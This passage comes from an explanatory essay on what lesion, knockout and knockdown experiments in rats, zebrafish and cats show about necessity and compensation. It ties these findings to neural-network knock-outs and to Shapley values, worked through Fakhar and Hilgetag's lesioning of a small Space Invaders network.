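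In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) avoided the second problem by using lesions throughout. They trained six rats to press three levers in one fixed order until the sequence was automatic. After lesions of the motor cortex, all but one returned to their earlier performance within days. Seven other rats had learned to press the levers in a changing order signalled by lights. After the same lesions, their success rate fell to about chance (1 in 12), and a month of further training did not restore it.

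In a third arrangement, rats practised the fixed sequence alongside the changing ones, and the lesion then disrupted the fixed sequence too. Mizes and colleagues explain this with a small neural network model. Deeper parts of the brain can take over a sequence if each movement reliably predicts the next, but practising the same presses in other orders breaks that link. Whether a rat needs its motor cortex for a movement thus depends on what else it has learned. Similarly, *K* in the two-unit networks depended on which solution training had happened to reach.

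### A missing gene and a suppressed gene

Geneticists also have two ways to remove a gene's function, and they often give different results. A knockout alters the DNA so that an animal has no working copy of the gene. A knockdown leaves the gene intact but stops cells from making its protein. Despite its name, a gene knockout is more like retraining a network without a part than knocking that part out of a trained network, because the animal develops without a working copy of the gene from the single-cell stage.

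Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, compared mutating a gene with knocking it down in zebrafish. The gene, *egfl7*, codes for a protein that helps form blood vessels. Fish with a severe mutation in it grew into fertile adults and looked normal, except that fewer than 5% had bleeding in the brain. When the researchers injected embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that blocks production of the protein, the blood vessels developed badly. The morpholino reduced the protein by about 80%, so the fish that kept some of it did worse than the fish that had none.

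To test whether the morpholino was simply toxic, Rossi and colleagues bred fish that each carried one mutant copy of the gene, injected the offspring and selected 32 embryos with damaged vessels. If toxicity were the cause, about 8 of the 32 should have had two mutant copies, 16 one copy and 8 none, but the actual numbers were 3, 12 and 17. Embryos with two mutant copies, which had no normal protein to lose, were largely unaffected, so most of the damage came from losing the protein. Suppressing the gene by another method, which blocks it from being read, also damaged the vessels.

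The mutants had compensated for the missing protein. Out of more than 6,000 proteins, only Emilin3a clearly differed in level between mutant and normal embryos. It shares an important section with the missing protein and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Several genes of the same family were more active in the mutants but not in the fish whose *egfl7* was suppressed with a morpholino. When Rossi and colleagues gave embryos extra Emilin along with the morpholino, a significant proportion developed normal circulation, which is good evidence that Emilin can stand in for the missing protein.

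Compensation of this kind occurs with other genes too. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace reports of it after gene knockouts back to yeast in 1969. *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* (2018) describes another zebrafish gene: a related gene took over when it was mutated, but not when it was suppressed.

According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024), the response is triggered by the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that cells read to make a protein. Rossi and colleagues found that mutating a second gene, *vegfaa*, raised the activity of a related gene, but blocking the function of the *vegfaa* protein did not, so the fish were not responding to the loss of function. The response is not always present, and some older fish show it when younger fish with the same mutation do not.

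### Where the matches break

These are the closest counterparts among the network experiments.

| Biological experiment | Closest network design | Result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing a region for a test | Knock-out | Skill disrupted | The drug takes time to act, so the brain may begin to adjust |
| Lesion after training, test days later | Recovery training | Skill intact | Recovery needed no practice at the task |
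| Lesion before training | Retraining without | Skill not learned | The rest of the brain had already developed with the region present |
| Mutation of *egfl7* | Retraining without | Nearly normal fish | Cells have an inherited response to faulty genes |
| Suppression of *egfl7* in the embryo | Retraining without, with incomplete removal | Damaged blood vessels | About a fifth of the protein remains, and nothing triggers the response |

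Recovery from lesions in trained animals has only a loose match in neural networks. Recovery training changes a network's weights to reduce its errors on a task, while Otchy's rats recovered without making any errors to learn from. The self-repair found in language models is also different, because it changes no weights. Homeostasis falls between the two, since it changes the neurons but uses no information about the task.

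Both groups of zebrafish developed with little or none of the protein, since the researchers injected the morpholino at the one-cell stage. The comparison is therefore between ways of removing the protein, not between early and late removal. Similarly, attempts to prevent induction heads from forming in neural networks gave different results depending on whether they used penalties or changes to the data. A closer match to knocking out part of a trained network is deleting a gene in an adult animal, which geneticists can do with an enzyme that a drug activates.

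Training also has no counterpart to the faulty messenger RNA. A retrained network compensates because the missing function raises its loss, whereas the mutant fish compensated because they had evolved a response to a particular kind of genetic damage. A healthy mutant therefore shows that fish can develop without the protein, but not that development would make up for whatever function was missing, as training often does.

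### When a second lesion reverses the first

In 1966, the physiologist James Sprague removed much of the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains. The cats ignored everything on the opposite side of their field of view. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head, on the other side of the brain. The cats began to respond again to objects on the side they had been ignoring.

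One explanation is that the two colliculi inhibit each other. Losing the cortex weakened the colliculus on the same side, which let the other colliculus suppress it, and removing the other colliculus ended the suppression. The details are still uncertain. But after the first lesion alone, a researcher would have concluded that cats need the cortex to respond to the affected side, and the second lesion shows that they don't. Similarly, removing both units of the two-unit network (3, −2) does less damage than removing unit 1 alone.

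A single lesion can also make a part look less important than it is. *Methods matter* (2018) describes two areas that control rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one.

Testing more parts one at a time cannot solve either problem, because the missing information is about combinations. The neuroscientist Paul Grobstein held a stricter view, that a lesion can prove that the surviving circuit is adequate for a behaviour but never that the lost one was necessary. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (2023) accepts this where a lesion's effects change over time or differ between people, but considers necessity a fair conclusion where they do not. Grobstein's rule is too strict for a trained network with frozen weights, because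 a knockout can show that this particular network needs a part. It is about right for the stronger claim that no network could perform the task without that part.

### Sharing out the credit

A *Shapley value* summarises what a part adds across every combination. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. For a network with *n* parts, let *v*(*S*) be its performance when only the parts in the group *S* are working. The Shapley value of part *i* is

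φ_i = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parts in it. The second bracket is what *i* adds to that group. The first is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the parts in *S* come before *i* when all the parts are put in random order.

Take the duplicates network from earlier, whose performance is 0 with neither part and 1 with A, with B or with both, so that each single knock-out costs 0. The only groups without A are the empty group and B by itself, and each has a weight of ½:

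φ_A = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½

By symmetry, φ_B is also ½. The values add up to 1, the whole performance, where the single knock-outs added up to 0.

Shapley values also help explain the two-unit networks. If performance is the reduction in loss compared with having no units, the values for (3, −2) are 3 and −2. For any weights that fit the task exactly, each unit's Shapley value equals its weight, so it measures the unit's actual share of the output. Knocking out the units one at a time raises the loss by 9 and 4 respectively, which doesn't show that their contributions have opposite signs.

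But the calculation uses only knock-out results, which are the same for the backup and duplicates networks, so the Shapley values for the backup network are also ½ and ½. These values also don't show that the network would perform just as well after retraining without either part.

### Lesioning every part of a small game player

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used Shapley values to test lesion inference on a network small enough to explain. They evolved both its connections and its weights with an algorithm, rather than training a fixed design. The network had 19 neurons and played the arcade game Space Invaders. It learned the game only modestly, with an average score of 337, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people.

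They first removed each neuron and each connection separately. Then they estimated Shapley values, since testing all combinations of 19 neurons would mean 524,288 lesioned networks, and the connections would require far more. For each part, they used 1,000 random orderings:

1. Put all the parts in random order.
2. Remove a group of parts that the order determines, leaving the target part in place, and record the score.
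3. Remove the target part as well and record the score again.
4. Average the difference between the two scores over all the orderings.

In the single lesions, removing neuron 0 barely affected the score, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This is puzzling because removing the neuron also removes that connection, along with ten others. By Shapley value, neuron 0 and its self-connection ranked highest. An input from neuron −4 had a large negative Shapley value, although removing it alone had made little difference.

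The wiring explains these results. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Neuron −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Cutting the self-connection lets neuron 0 overpower the other actions, so the player freezes. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well leaves nothing to excite neuron 0, so the player recovers, which is a Sprague effect.

A simplified version that scores playing as 1 and freezing as 0 gives the same signs. The network plays when both connections are intact, when only the input is missing, and when both are missing. It freezes when only the self-connection is missing.

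φ_self = ½ · (1 − 1) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½

φ_input = ½ · (0 − 1) + ½ · (1 − 1) = −½

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how pairs of connections interact. They took the value of the pair together and subtracted the value of each connection when the other is missing. Interchangeable parts give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, a sign of redundancy. The simplified pair here gives 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1, a sign that the two connections work together. In the real network, this pair had the strongest positive interaction of any pair.

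Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. The lesions that changed the correlations most also lowered the score most, but the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values. Agreement between two measurements of the same single lesions therefore doesn't confirm the ranking from single lesions, since both miss the effects of combined lesions.

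Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased picture. That is fair for the input from neuron −4, whose harmful influence no single lesion revealed. It is less clear for neuron 0. The intact network plays about as well without it, so the single lesion correctly shows that this network does not need the neuron. Its high Shapley value comes from networks that have lost many other parts, which never occur in normal play. The experiment also used a single evolved network with fixed connections, so it shows how a Sprague effect can arise without plasticity but not how often it does. As Fakhar and Hilgetag say, a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They worked out what the parts compute by examining the wiring.
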